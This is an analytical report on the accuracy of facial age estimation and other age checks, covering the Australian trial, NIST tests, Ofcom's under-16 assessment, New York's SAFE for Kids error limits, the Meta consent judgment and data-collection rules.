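Someone who can retry an age check needs to pass only once. If each attempt has probability *f* of passing, independently of the others, the chance of passing at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For someone aged exactly 17 in the worked example, three attempts raise the chance of passing from 37% to 76% at a cut-off of 18. At a challenge age of 25, ten attempts raise the chance from 0.5% to about 5%.

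Real errors are correlated, so these calculations can be badly wrong. A 17-year-old who looks 25 in one photo will probably look older than 17 in the next, so retries raise the chance of passing by less than the formula predicts. Correlation also makes a second check less useful. If two face estimators make exactly the same mistakes, requiring users to pass both still admits 5% of 17-year-olds, rather than the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent.

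Several results suggest that much of the error is specific to the person and recurs across algorithms and photos. NIST ran six algorithms on daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, and all six tended to overestimate his age, which suggests that buying a second face estimator from another company may add little protection. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, reported that giving Idemia's software an earlier photo of the same person, with their age at that time, reduced its mean absolute error from 3.0 to 2.0 years. An improvement that large would be unlikely if the software's errors on the two photos were unrelated.

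But some of the error does change between photos. Estimates of Kalina's age changed by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years from one day to the next, depending on the algorithm. Users can also learn from failed attempts. In a video of one NIST researcher, estimates tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. A teenager who discovers a trick like that could be more likely to pass than the formula for independent attempts predicts. NIST's published rates do not cover such behaviour, because the test uses stored photos and excludes disguises and repeated attempts at a camera.

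A service can take several photos of a user without giving them several chances to pass if it averages the results. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (Bovo, Loukas and Davis, 2026) reports a test of this method on photos of the backs of people's hands, taken by a virtual reality headset. Averaging the scores from four photos reduced the share of 16- and 17-year-olds wrongly accepted from 6% to zero, while the share of adults who passed stayed at 48%. The test set included only seven people aged 16 or 17, so the true rate of wrong acceptances may well be above zero.

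## What independent trials found

Independent tests matter because vendors can choose which of their error rates to advertise. The Australian government paid for the broadest test, which reported in August 2025, a few months before the country's age limit for social media took effect. NIST runs a much larger test on official photographs. In both tests, estimates of age from a person's face are typically wrong by two to four years. That is accurate enough to tell most 12-year-olds from most 30-year-olds, but nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds in the Australian tests passed as 16.

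### How the Australian trial worked

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) covered 48 vendors and more than 60 technologies. Part D, on age estimation, draws on 13 vendors and about 28,000 tests of facial images.

A British body that certifies age assurance products ran the trial. It stands to gain if governments conclude that these products work and need certificates, and one of its headline findings is that vendors are ready for certification. This is no reason to dismiss its figures, several of which are unflattering to the vendors, but its summaries are more favourable to them than its tables are.

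The testers used school students and mystery shoppers, who try out a service as ordinary customers would. Most of the tests took place in schools, so the evidence is strongest for ages 13 to 19. A student could probably take tests with several vendors, in which case far fewer than 28,000 people took part.

Some of the trial's conclusions rest on tests like these and others on documents.

| Subject | How the trial examined it |
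|---|---|
| Estimation from faces | Tests with students and mystery shoppers |
| Estimation from hand movements | Tests with students and mystery shoppers |
| Meta's and Snap's own age checks | Documents and interviews |
| Estimation from heartbeat, grip or walking style | Published research |
| What vendors do with facial images | Largely vendors' statements, privacy policies and interviews |

The lack of field tests of Meta's and Snap's age checks matters because the Australian law covers their platforms. Meta said it estimates users' ages from their faces when they try to change their date of birth, and Snap said it does so at sign-up or before a user opens an age-sensitive filter. The Age Check Certification Scheme cited these uses as evidence that face estimation is "operationally mature", but it published no error rates for either company's check.

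To assess privacy, the trial compared vendors' descriptions of their products with their privacy policies. Agreement between the two shows that a vendor is consistent, but it is weak evidence that the vendor deletes photos from its servers.

### Results for an age limit of 16

The trial's most useful table gives error rates for an age limit of 16, the limit in Australian law. It combines 12,623 tests of six vendors' products, apparently with no margin for error around the cut-off.

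| True age | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% | – |
| 13 | 38% | – |
| 14 | 59% | – |
| 15 | 73% | – |
| 16 | – | 14% |
| 17 | – | 9% |
| 18 | – | 2% |
| 19 | – | 6% |
| 20 | – | 4% |
| 21 and over | – | 1% |

The products overestimated teenagers' ages. The average 15-year-old is about 15 and a half, so fewer than half should pass if estimates are too high as often as they are too low. The 73% pass rate and the spread of errors in the same table suggest that the products overestimated the average 15-year-old's age by a little over two years. Athar and colleagues found the same bias in India's identity system.

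The results would have been worse if the testers had not left out two of the eight vendors for "consistent poor performance". The testers argued that including them would unfairly skew the results. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to show what decent products can do, but a platform choosing a vendor would want to know that two did so badly, and by how much.

The figure for 15-year-olds also comes from a small sample of 374 tests, or about 62 per vendor. If the same students tried every product, those tests may cover only about 60 students. The table gives a margin of error for the average error in years, but not for the share of teenagers who passed.

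The accompanying summary covers only false rejections and misstates their rates as 8.5% at age 16 and 2.6% at age 17, where the table has 13.9% and 8.7%. The summary's figures are close to the table's for ages 17 and 18, so they may come from the wrong columns.

### What a higher cut-off would do

The Age Check Certification Scheme recommends a cut-off of at least 19 for an age limit of 16, reasoning that the products reliably accepted more than 95% of eligible people only from age 19. This confuses true age with estimated age. The 95% figure is for people whose true age was 19, tested with a cut-off at an estimated age of 16. It cannot show how many 15-year-olds would pass a cut-off of 19, or how many 16-year-olds would fail.

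The table below gives a rough estimate based on the trial's measured pass rates at 16 and measured spread of errors (a standard deviation of about 2.9 years at both ages). It assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

| Cut-off | 15-year-olds who pass | 16-year-olds sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (measured) | 73% | 14% |
| 19 | About 35% | About half |
| 21 | About 14% | About three-quarters |
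| 25 | Under 1% | Nearly all |

These projections treat six products as one, so they could be fairly inaccurate for any one vendor. But they are hard to reconcile with the trial's statement that false acceptances "tend to zero" once the estimated age reaches 19 or 20.

The most accurate products did better, with a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years. Suppose a product has an error of 1.5 years, with no bias and errors that again follow a bell curve. At a cut-off of 19, it would pass only about 3% of people aged 15 and a half, but it would send about 90% of those aged 16 and a half to a second check. A better estimator therefore prevents most false acceptances, but most 16-year-olds, whom the law allows in, still have to prove their age in another way.

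The Age Check Certification Scheme answers such criticism by calling it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect face estimation to enforce an exact age without a margin of error or a buffer (a range of ages around the limit where users need another check). In its view, estimation can quickly clear people who are obviously old enough and leave the rest to another method. This is a good defence of estimation as a first stage, but it does not support using a face scan alone to enforce an age limit of 16.

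The trial also found that some companies using the products did not know how to set a buffer. Vendors' guidance was often too vague, and some systems returned only a yes or no, with no measure of confidence. A company that received "yes" for a 15-year-old would have no reason to ask for an ID.

An age limit of 13 produced a similar pattern. Across seven vendors, 63% of 12-year-olds passed and 24% of 13-year-olds failed. A face scan with a cut-off of 13 would therefore do little to enforce a chatbot's minimum age of 13.

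### Results for an age limit of 18

The trial's performance chapter has no comparable table for an age limit of 18. Its headline figure is that most products correctly accepted at least 92% of adults when the cut-off was 19. That helps estimate how many adults a service would inconvenience, but the share of 17-year-olds who passed matters more for child protection.

The trial does give the mean absolute error for each age group:

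| True age | Mean absolute error | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 3.24 years | 4,605 |
| 13–15 | 2.74 years | 8,499 |
| 16–17 | 2.15 years | 3,846 |
| 18–20 | 2.41 years | 8,517 |
| 21–30 | 3.68 years | 1,077 |

Age estimates are most accurate for people aged 16 and 17, which helps in enforcing an age limit of 18. The Age Check Certification Scheme writes that performance improves with age, partly because there are more training photos of older people. But the error rises again after 17 and is largest for people in their twenties. That group had only 1,077 tests, so the increase could partly reflect who took part.

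According to the trial, false acceptances for an age limit of 18 become negligible at an estimated age of 21 or 22, but its data support the more cautious challenge age of 25 in Ofcom's example. The 17-year-olds in the table for an age limit of 16 also had their ages overestimated. If their errors follow a bell curve, more than a tenth of them would still pass at a cut-off of 22, compared with 1% or 2% at 25.

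### Skin tone, sex and Indigenous background

The trial sorted people by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify skin by its reaction to sunlight. Type 1 is the lightest and type 6 the darkest.

| Skin type | Tests | Mean absolute error | Ratio to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10,665 | 2.55 years | 0.94 |
| 3–4 | 10,107 | 2.60 years | 0.96 |
| 5–6 | 2,268 | 3.01 years | 1.11 |

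The error was 18% larger for people with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The Age Check Certification Scheme offers two explanations. Dark skin reflects less light back to the camera, which leaves the software less detail to analyse, and developers have trained their models on too few photos of people with dark skin.

Whether a gap of 18% is acceptable depends on the rule used to judge it. The testers first considered a limit of 1% in an international standard for age verification, but found its wording too ambiguous to apply. They instead chose the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to look for discrimination in hiring. Under that rule, a group's selection rate is cause for concern if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The testers adapted the rule to errors by accepting any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, so all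 three groups passed.

The adaptation is a weak test. The ratios compare each group with an average that includes the group itself, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. The Age Check Certification Scheme also describes a ratio below 0.80 as the warning sign, although a low ratio here means a group has fewer errors. The most serious problem is that the rule was made for decisions, such as whether an applicant gets a job, but the trial applied it to an average number of years.

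A modest difference in average error can produce a large difference in false acceptance rates. Suppose two groups have mean absolute errors of 2.55 and 3.01 years, as in the trial, and their errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve. At a challenge age of 25, the software passes 0.6% of people aged exactly 17 in the first group and 1.7% in the second, nearly three times the rate, even though the errors comfortably satisfy the trial's rule. At a cut-off of 18, the rates are almost the same, at 38% and 40%.

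The trial report suggests breaking down false acceptance rates by skin tone and age limit as a possible refinement. These figures matter most for a law meant to protect children. The report also lists "increased false positives" for people with darker skin among the problems vendors still need to fix.

There is less evidence on how accuracy differs by sex. The executive summary mentions lower accuracy for "female-presenting individuals near policy thresholds", while a later chapter describes parity across age and gender as acceptable. The chapter on demographic differences gives no error figures by sex that could settle the matter.

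It gives none for Indigenous Australians either. The Age Check Certification Scheme found no statistically significant evidence that the products worked worse for First Nations users, but it also called its samples inadequate. A small sample can easily miss a serious problem. If a product wrongly rejected 10% of users in general but 20% of First Nations users, a standard significance test on a sample of 50 First Nations users would miss the difference more than four times in ten.

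First Nations Australians are also among the people the trial describes as less likely to hold official ID, so someone whose age the face scan misjudges may have no document to correct the mistake.

### NIST's tests on official photographs

NIST's sample is large enough to avoid many of these problems. Its evaluation is open to developers worldwide and has no end date. According to NIST, taking part is free, and developers may submit software at any time, as long as four months have passed since their last submission.

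Facial age estimation software has improved, though perhaps less than advertising suggests. In a test that NIST published in 2014, using 6 million images, the best algorithm had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives an error of 3.08 years from NIST's tests. If the two figures are comparable, the error has fallen by about 28%.

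In a 2024 report, Hanaoka and colleagues tested six algorithms on about 11.5 million photos from visa applications, applications for immigration benefits, border crossings and police mugshots. The report is the baseline for the current evaluation. Accuracy varied with sex, region of birth, image quality and age, and errors were almost always larger for women than for men. The best algorithm for one group was not always the best for another. A platform with users in many countries would therefore need separate results for each region, since a good average could hide high error rates in one of them.

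Even detailed results on official photographs may not carry over to phone selfies. People in visa photos and mugshots usually face the camera in even light with a neutral expression, often while an official watches. A teenager taking a selfie chooses the angle, expression and lighting. A phone held at arm's length also distorts the proportions of a face, and many phones smooth the skin automatically. Some of these differences could make a person look younger and others older, so it is hard to predict which way the error rates would move.

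There is some evidence that the type of photo affects the accuracy of age estimates. The Indian system that Athar and colleagues tested overestimated young people's ages far more on some sets of photos than on others. The Age Check Certification Scheme also warns that posed or high-resolution photos are not representative of webcam images and mobile selfies.

NIST's evaluation used enough photos to measure rare errors in small groups, but not the kind of photos that a social network receives. The Australian trial tested live systems under more realistic conditions, but with too few people for precise results. A regulator would ideally want a sample of selfies as large as NIST's set of photos.

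### Ofcom's assessment of checks at 16

In June 2026, DSIT, the British government's technology department, asked Ofcom to assess how services could reliably tell whether someone is over 16. The government wanted an answer by October, while it prepared the rules for its social media age limit.

Griffiths (2026), who leads Ofcom's online safety work, wrote to the department that Ofcom's initial view was that checks at 16 should be technically feasible, but that fewer methods were available than at 18 and accuracy around the age limit would be a challenge. Some services would also need to separate users at both 16 and 18, because different duties apply at each age.

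Ofcom published its assessment on October 29. It identified four methods as "currently capable of being highly effective", according to Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s*:

- matching a photo ID to a live image of the user
- digital ID services, which verify a person once and then confirm their age to other services
- checks against the age that a bank has on record
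- facial age estimation

Ofcom's list for age 18 has seven methods. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *UK social media ban* that credit cards, mobile network checks and email-based checks are left off the list for age 16 because they can only show that a person is an adult. Adults can still use them to get onto a social network, so the shorter list mainly affects 16- and 17-year-olds, who are also the hardest people to classify by face estimation.

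Ofcom accepts that face estimates can be wrong by several years at this age. *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (VPNLab.io, 2026) reports that Ofcom suggests a challenge age. Users who appear younger than the challenge age would face a second check, which will often need an official document. Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that Ofcom expects official ID to serve as a "backstop", and that about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence.

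Press reports differ on how large a share this is. Stanciuc writes that 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID, while VPNLab.io gives the same percentage for everyone aged 16 and over. The second version is more plausible, because 150,000 is 6% of 2.5 million, and the UK has only about 1.6 million 16- and 17-year-olds. The share of that age group without either document is therefore probably around 9%.

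Going by the Australian figures, about three-quarters of 16-year-olds would need a second check if the challenge age were 21. If 9% of them had no passport or licence, and no other method worked for them, a platform would turn away roughly 7% of all 16-year-olds. Banking checks should lower that figure, since Ofcom estimates that about 90% of 16- and 17-year-olds have a bank account. But teenagers without ID may often lack a bank account too.

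Ofcom was more sceptical of age inference. Griffiths noted that some services had relied on it in Australia, but wrote that the evidence did not yet show it could support an age limit of 16 effectively while preserving privacy. According to VPNLab.io, Ofcom sees inference as a way to find under-16s who have already got past the first check. Platforms may still be able to use inference to spare some adults a new check, because a long account history is much better evidence that someone is over 30 than that they have just turned 16.

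The wording "capable of being highly effective" describes a type of check, not a particular product. Among the face estimation products in the Australian trial, Yoti's correctly accepted over 94% of eligible users from age 13 upwards, but two others did so badly at 16 that the testers excluded them. A British platform that chooses a method from Ofcom's list therefore still needs test results for the product it buys.

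### What the trials did not measure

The students and mystery shoppers in Australia had little reason to cheat. The testers did try some deception, and one vendor's product withstood spoof images and prerecorded selfies. But a 15-year-old who wants an account can try for weeks, ask friends what works and get an older sibling to do the face scan. Jackson reports that Ofcom considers no method completely robust against circumvention and plans to publish a report on it within a year of the British age limit taking effect.

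The error tables also cover only single face checks, without the second checks and retries that a real platform would use. The trial's reported success rate in its school tests was 92%. If that means 92% of students completed the check, 8% got no result, and how a platform treats those users could matter more than a small improvement in accuracy.

Older adults are nearly absent from the trial's detailed results. Its breakdown of errors by age stops at 30, and the table for an age limit of 16 puts everyone aged 21 or over in one group. The executive summary mentions that accuracy is lower for older adults but doesn't show by how much. Underestimating a 60-year-old's age by ten years wouldn't change the result of a check for an age limit of 16 or 18, but it could exclude them from a benefit or service reserved for older people.

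An accuracy test cannot show what happens to the children a service correctly rejects. Some may stop using social media, and others may move to a smaller service with weaker protections. Griffiths calls this displacement and promises a report on it during the first year of the British age limit.

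## Error limits written into law

In the Australian trial, face scans passed nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds as 16. Australian law sets no limit on such errors. Starting January 25, 2027, New York's rules will let social media platforms rely on an age check only if it keeps false acceptances below a stated percentage at each age. A court judgment against Meta sets similar limits for Facebook and Instagram in 47 states.

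### New York's limits

New York's legislators left the percentages to the state's attorney general. The SAFE for Kids Act requires the attorney general to identify appropriate levels of accuracy, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The attorney general must also consider what the checks cost, how well they work and how large the platform is.

New York's final rules, released on July 28, 2026, let a method pass at most 0.1% of children aged 0 to 7, 1% of those aged 8 to 13, 2% of those aged 14 and 15, 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds, according to Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*. A method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to circumvent it.

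The sliding scale seems sensible because a 17-year-old is much harder to tell from an adult than a 9-year-old is, and getting a personalised feed a few months early probably does less harm than getting one years early. In its comments on the draft, the NYC Health Department (2025) called the tiers promising but worried that false acceptance rates could differ widely by sex, ethnicity and image quality. The limits do not prevent that. A method that wrongly accepts as adults 1% of boys aged 14 and 15 and 3% of girls the same age still meets the 2% limit if the tester examines equal numbers of each.

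### How inconclusive results count

Summaries of the rules seem to disagree about inconclusive results, because the rules contain two accuracy tests. Rescorla and Cooper (2025), in *New York Office of the Attorney General's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE)*, comments on the draft for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describe both:

- The accuracy minimum applies to every method. It counts false acceptances, and leaves out inconclusive results and users who fail or refuse to provide the data requested.
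- The total accuracy minimum applies to at least one of the methods a platform offers. It adds false acceptances and inconclusive results together and holds the sum to the same percentages.

The final rules keep both tests, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Assuming their definitions did not change, a platform can use a method that often gives no result only if it also uses one that nearly always does. Email-based checks are probably an example of the first kind. Rescorla and Cooper note that age inference returns no result for people with few records, and most 10-year-olds presumably have very few. An email check could therefore meet the accuracy minimum but would almost certainly fail the total accuracy minimum.

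The total accuracy minimum also limits New York's presumption that a user is an adult when every check is inconclusive. *New York's SAFE for Kids Act*, by PRIVO, a company that sells parental consent services, explains that the user must first complete all the required methods, at least one of which meets the total accuracy minimum. Suppose that method is a face scan that wrongly passes 1% of 14- and 15-year-olds as adults and gives no answer for another 1%. Even if the platform's other methods are inconclusive for everyone, the presumption admits only the 1% of these teenagers the scan could not classify.

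The draft also made the presumption harder to abuse by defining "inconclusive" to require that the user had supplied everything the platform requested and that the system had not detected circumvention. A 15-year-old who covers the camera would not benefit, because they haven't supplied the requested image. One who deliberately takes a dark, blurred selfie might still benefit, unless the software detects the circumvention.

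How to count estimates just above 18 is less clear. If a platform sets its cut-off at 21 and estimates a user's age as 19, it could record the user as a minor or the result as inconclusive. Rescorla and Cooper found the draft unclear on this, although its examples suggested "minor". In the earlier worked example of estimation error, about 31% of 17-year-olds get an estimate between 18 and 21. If those results count as inconclusive, the face estimator cannot meet the total accuracy minimum, which allows only 15%. If they count as minors, it can meet the minimum, but adults with the same estimates are falsely rejected, and the rules do not limit false rejections.

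### Annual certification

An accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which ran the Australian trial, offers this service. According to its notice *Implementation of the New York SAFE for Kids Act* (2026), the draft requires a method to meet an international standard for age assurance, or an equivalent industry one, as well as New York's own limits. The scheme described itself as the only accredited body then offering certification against the two standards the draft named. It advised new applicants to apply within 30 days of publication for the best chance of being certified in time. A single certifier could easily become a bottleneck, and this one would benefit if other governments copied New York.

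The draft was also vague about how many people a certifier must test. It asked for "statistically significant" results, with New York's population as a baseline. Rescorla and Cooper object that statistical significance is for testing hypotheses and means little when measuring a rate. They add that a measurement's precision depends on the sample size, not the state's population. They recommend that the rules state a margin of error and a confidence level.

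Verifying a low error limit takes a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that a method passes no more than 0.1% of children under 8, a certifier would have to test about 3,000 of them with no false acceptances. The 2% limit for ages 14 and 15 would require about 150 tests with none. The Australian trial ran only about 62 tests per vendor on 15-year-olds, so even a perfect score would be compatible with an actual false acceptance rate of nearly 5%.

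### The Meta judgment

On August 26, 2026, a federal judge in California signed a consent judgment between Meta and the attorneys general who had sued it, and the judgment took effect the next day (PPC Land, 2026). A consent judgment is a settlement that a court can enforce like any other order. The digital rights group EFF (2026) lists the parties as every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas, plus the District of Columbia and four territories, for a total of 52. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the number in the coalition at 51.

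The agreement, which EFF quotes, sets stricter limits for methods that Meta licenses from vendors than for methods it develops itself. Within one year, a licensed method may pass no more than 3% of minors aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. The limits for Meta's own methods are 7% and 14% after one year, and 5% and 10% after two. Meta cannot get the looser limits by building a copy of a vendor's product, because the agreement treats a functionally identical method as a licensed one.

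Meta's own methods have a more generous schedule, perhaps because a model that infers age from behaviour on Instagram needs data on real users and time to improve, while a platform can buy a face scan that a vendor has already tested. The schedule also allows the company with the most data about its users to meet a weaker standard than its suppliers.

New York's limits are stricter than the Meta judgment's for younger teenagers and looser for older ones. If 16- and 17-year-olds were equally common, a method that just met New York's limits at both ages would pass 11.5% of them combined, which exceeds Meta's 10% limit. But Meta's limits apply to wider age bands, so good results at one age can offset bad results at another. A licensed method could pass 4% of 16-year-olds and 16% of 17-year-olds and still average 10%, while New York would reject it for exceeding 15% at age 17.

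### Utah and Germany

Utah's Minor Protection in Social Media Act of 2024 set a single figure, requiring platforms to identify whether an account holder is a minor "with an accuracy rate of at least 95%". A federal judge blocked the law in September 2024, before it took effect.

Overall accuracy is a poor legal standard because, as the worked example showed, it depends heavily on the ages of the people tested. A platform where 5% of users are minors could reach 95% accuracy by classifying everyone as an adult.

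Germany has regulated the cut-off instead. When the country's youth media regulator, the KJM, first approved face estimation for adult content in 2022, it required a buffer of five years, so users had to look at least 23. An inspector can easily check that setting, but how many minors it stops depends on the software's accuracy. In the worked example, where the mean absolute error is 2.5 years, about 4% of 17-year-olds pass a cut-off of 23. With an error of 1.5 years, about 0.2% do.

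| Rule | What it limits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| New York, every method | False acceptances: 0.1% to 15%, depending on age | Inconclusive results, missing data, false rejections |
| New York, at least one method | False acceptances plus inconclusive results: the same percentages | Missing data, false rejections |
| Meta, licensed methods | False acceptances: 3% at 13–15, 10% at 16–17 | Circumvention, false rejections |
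| Meta, its own methods | False acceptances: 7% and 14% after one year, 5% and 10% after two | Circumvention, false rejections |
| Utah (blocked) | Overall errors: 5% | Any breakdown by age or type of error |
| Germany | The cut-off: five years above the legal age | Measured error rates |

New York deals with circumvention separately, through its 98% detection requirement. The Meta judgment instead requires measures such as a limit on attempts and continued monitoring of accounts that have passed as adult.

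### What New York's limits mean for a face scan

The worked example is a rough guide to the cut-off a platform would need. Ages here are in whole years, so "17" includes people about to turn 18.

| Age | New York's limit | Cut-off that just meets it | Share who pass at 21.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% | Below 18 | Almost none |
| 8–13 | 1% | 19.3 | 0.1% |
| 14–15 | 2% | 21.5 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% | 20.9 | 5.5% |
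| 17 | 15% | 20.8 | 10% |

The platform has to satisfy every row, so the limit for 14- and 15-year-olds determines the cut-off. A platform that looked only at the 15% allowed at age 17 would set its cut-off too low. Even with a cut-off of 21.5, the scan passes about 2.8% of 15-year-olds, which is within the limit only because it passes fewer 14-year-olds.

At that cut-off, about 83% of 18-year-olds fail the scan, as do half of 21-year-olds and a tenth of 25-year-olds. The Meta judgment's limits for licensed methods have almost the same effect in this example. They require a cut-off of about 21.1, at which 79% of 18-year-olds fail.

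More accurate software helps less than one might expect. Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline* reports that Yoti's internal tests found a mean absolute error of 1.1 years for ages 13 to 17. If the same error applied to 18-year-olds, New York's limits would require a cut-off at an estimated age of about 19, and about 63% of 18-year-olds would fail. The limit for 17-year-olds would determine the cut-off, because an estimator this accurate would rarely classify a 15-year-old as an adult but could not reliably distinguish between people a few months apart in age.

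Real products may need a higher cut-off than the example suggests. In NIST's tests on immigration photos, one algorithm passed about 10% of 17-year-olds at a cut-off of 25, compared with 0.9% in the example. A platform also needs a higher cut-off if its software overestimates young people's ages. If the software adds two years to everyone's age, the platform can raise its cut-off by two years without turning away more adults, but if it adds two years only to under-18s, the same increase turns away many more adults.

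### No limit on false rejections

New York's rules would let a platform turn away those 18-year-olds, because the rules require certifiers to measure false rejections but do not limit how many there can be. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that platforms generally do not have to offer more than one method. If a face scan met both accuracy tests, a platform could apparently offer only that and leave most 18-year-olds to appeal.

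The attorney general's office considered a limit unnecessary because platforms already want adults to pass, according to Rescorla and Cooper. They reply that platforms also care about the cost of offering extra methods and helping users through them. A platform may therefore choose not to spend the money on adults who are expensive to classify.

Their comments collect evidence that each common method fails many young adults:

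| Method | Young adults it fails |
|---|---|
| Inference from an email address | 11% to 25% of those aged 18 to 29, depending on age and sex |
| Yoti's face estimation in the Australian trial | 53% at 18, 32% at 20, none from 22 |
| Government photo ID | 15% of those aged 18 and 19 do not have a valid one |

Rescorla and Cooper propose a limit on the share of adults who fail every method a platform offers. They leave the percentage blank because there is too little evidence from actual use to choose one. The figures above give only a wide range for this share. The email check fails 18% of women aged 18 to 24, so if failures of the three methods were independent, about 1.4% of 18-year-old women would fail all three. But someone without a driving licence may well have little email history too. If everyone without ID also failed the other two checks, the figure would be 15%.

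Leaving out a limit on false rejections is easier to defend in New York than it would be for a pornography site, because an adult who fails the check can still use the platform, with posts in chronological order and without notifications about personalised feeds at night. The consequences are worse under the Meta judgment. EFF notes that the agreement also sets no limit on false rejections, and a misclassified adult gets a teen account, which by default allows two hours of use a day and mostly shuts down between midnight and 6 am. Meta must offer an appeal and decide it in a "timely manner", but the agreement sets no deadline.

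### Combined methods and staged attacks

New York applies its error limits to each method separately, but a platform may offer several methods and accept a user who passes any one. Suppose a platform offers three methods that each pass 15% of 17-year-olds. All three meet the limit, but if their errors are independent, 39% of 17-year-olds can pass at least one. Under the same assumption, three methods that each pass 2% of users aged 14 and 15 would together admit nearly 6%. Correlated errors would lower these totals, but a certifier who tests each method separately cannot tell by how much.

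The Knight-Georgetown Institute accepts that limits on individual methods are useful, because they keep out products that work badly on their own. It wants future rules to add a standard for the whole process. That would bring New York closer to Ofcom's approach in Britain.

The institute also criticises the 98% detection rate because the result depends on which attacks the certifier stages. Suppose software detects every printed photo held up to the camera but only half of borrowed IDs. It scores 98.5% in a test with 970 photos and 30 borrowed IDs, and 95% in a test with 900 photos and 100 borrowed IDs. The draft told certifiers to follow a recognised testing standard or, if there was none, to weight attacks by how common they are, which helps, though nobody knows precisely which methods teenagers will use.

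Rescorla and Cooper also see a privacy problem with the fixed 98% target. A New York teenager can use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another state, and a platform might need precise location data to detect this. As circumvention spreads, the target could push platforms to collect more data or block some devices. They would instead require platforms to take appropriate steps against the most common forms of circumvention. This would be more flexible but would bring back the uncertainty that New York's numbers were supposed to remove.

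Platforms must keep test results for ten years, but the rules do not require them to publish the certification reports, so the public may never learn how well the certified methods work. California's proposed rules for its own law on addictive feeds would require platforms to publish figures on how well their methods identify minors. The rules would set no numerical limit on errors, requiring only that a method be "reasonably effective", according to the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*. They would also forbid platforms from treating someone as an adult on the basis of an inconclusive result, so a platform that relied on New York's presumption would need a different default for Californians.

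### Objections to the whole scheme

Internet companies object to the rules themselves, not only to the details. In *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, the trade group NetChoice calls laws of this kind "categorically unconstitutional" and argues that parents should make decisions about children's feeds. Another trade group, CCIA (2025), told the attorney general that choosing what to show a user is protected editorial discretion, even if the feed is called addictive. If a court agreed, the rules would be invalid however accurate the age checks were.

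Annual certification could burden smaller services most, since a certificate probably costs about the same however many users a platform has. A small platform can reduce that burden by licensing a method that a vendor has already certified. Companies that sell age checks have been more favourable. Verifymy, which sells email-based checks and would benefit from the rules, told Biometric Update that New York's limits for 16- and 17-year-olds were "pragmatic".

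Age checks also collect personal data from adults. To reduce this, the privacy group EPIC (2025) proposed turning off personalised feeds and night-time notifications by default for everyone and checking only users who ask to turn them on. Adults who are content with a chronological feed would not need a check, but many might ask for the personalised feed, which would reduce the benefit.

The attorney general's office argued that age checks are feasible because Instagram and other platforms had already introduced them voluntarily, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. This shows that platforms can run checks, but not that those checks meet New York's error limits.

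The better argument for the rules is that a company can find out whether its method is accurate enough before the rules take effect. British companies have to guess what Ofcom will accept as "highly effective", while a vendor in New York can test its method on 14- and 15-year-olds and compare the error rate with the 2% limit. The attorney general can also tighten the percentages or add a limit on false rejections without the legislature amending the act. Certification reports should provide evidence for such changes, since they must include false acceptances, false rejections and inconclusive results.

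## Limits on the data a check may collect

If age assurance laws limited only errors, a platform could photograph every user's passport and keep the pictures for years. The laws therefore also restrict data, in four ways that people often group together as "privacy".

| Limit | Question it answers | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | What may the service ask for? | Australia and New York: government ID cannot be the only option |
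| Deletion | How long may anyone keep it? | Australia: platforms must destroy it after use |
| Purpose | What else may anyone do with it? | Meta judgment: no advertising based on retained data about children |
| Unlinkability | Can anyone connect a person to the sites they visit? | France: "double anonymity" for pornography sites |

A check can meet some of these limits and break others. Suppose a visitor to a pornography site uploads a passport to a vendor, which deletes the image after a minute and uses it for nothing else. The vendor has met the limits on retention and reuse, but it received a name and a passport number when it only needed to know whether the visitor was old enough. It also knows which site sent the visitor.

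### Rules on collection and deletion

Under Australia's age limit for social media, a platform that checks ages with a government ID or an accredited digital ID service must also offer a reasonable alternative. It must destroy the personal information it collected for the check after using it for that purpose, and it needs the user's consent for most other uses. These duties seem not to apply to much of age inference, because they cover only information that a platform collected at least partly to check ages. For example, a platform might infer someone's age from ten years of birthday messages that it collected for another reason.

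New York requires at least one method that works without government ID, both for the original check and for an appeal, according to Inside Privacy. Rescorla and Cooper (2025), in *Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) Comments*, warned that a platform could satisfy a rule of this kind by offering a face scan that rejects many adults and then falling back on ID. Covering appeals narrows this gap, but an appeal method without ID can also reject most of the people who try it. A face scan strict enough for New York's error limits may reject most 18-year-olds, who would then use the fallback. Strict limits on false acceptances can therefore lead a platform to collect more documents.

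Even the meaning of "delete" is disputed. New York's draft defined it as destroying, removing or de-identifying information. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) asked the state to drop de-identification, because researchers have repeatedly re-identified supposedly anonymous records. Rescorla and Cooper wanted the definition to include the common method of encrypting each user's record with a separate key and later destroying only the key. Both changes make sense, because a selfie with the name removed still shows the face, and nobody can read an encrypted record once its key is destroyed.

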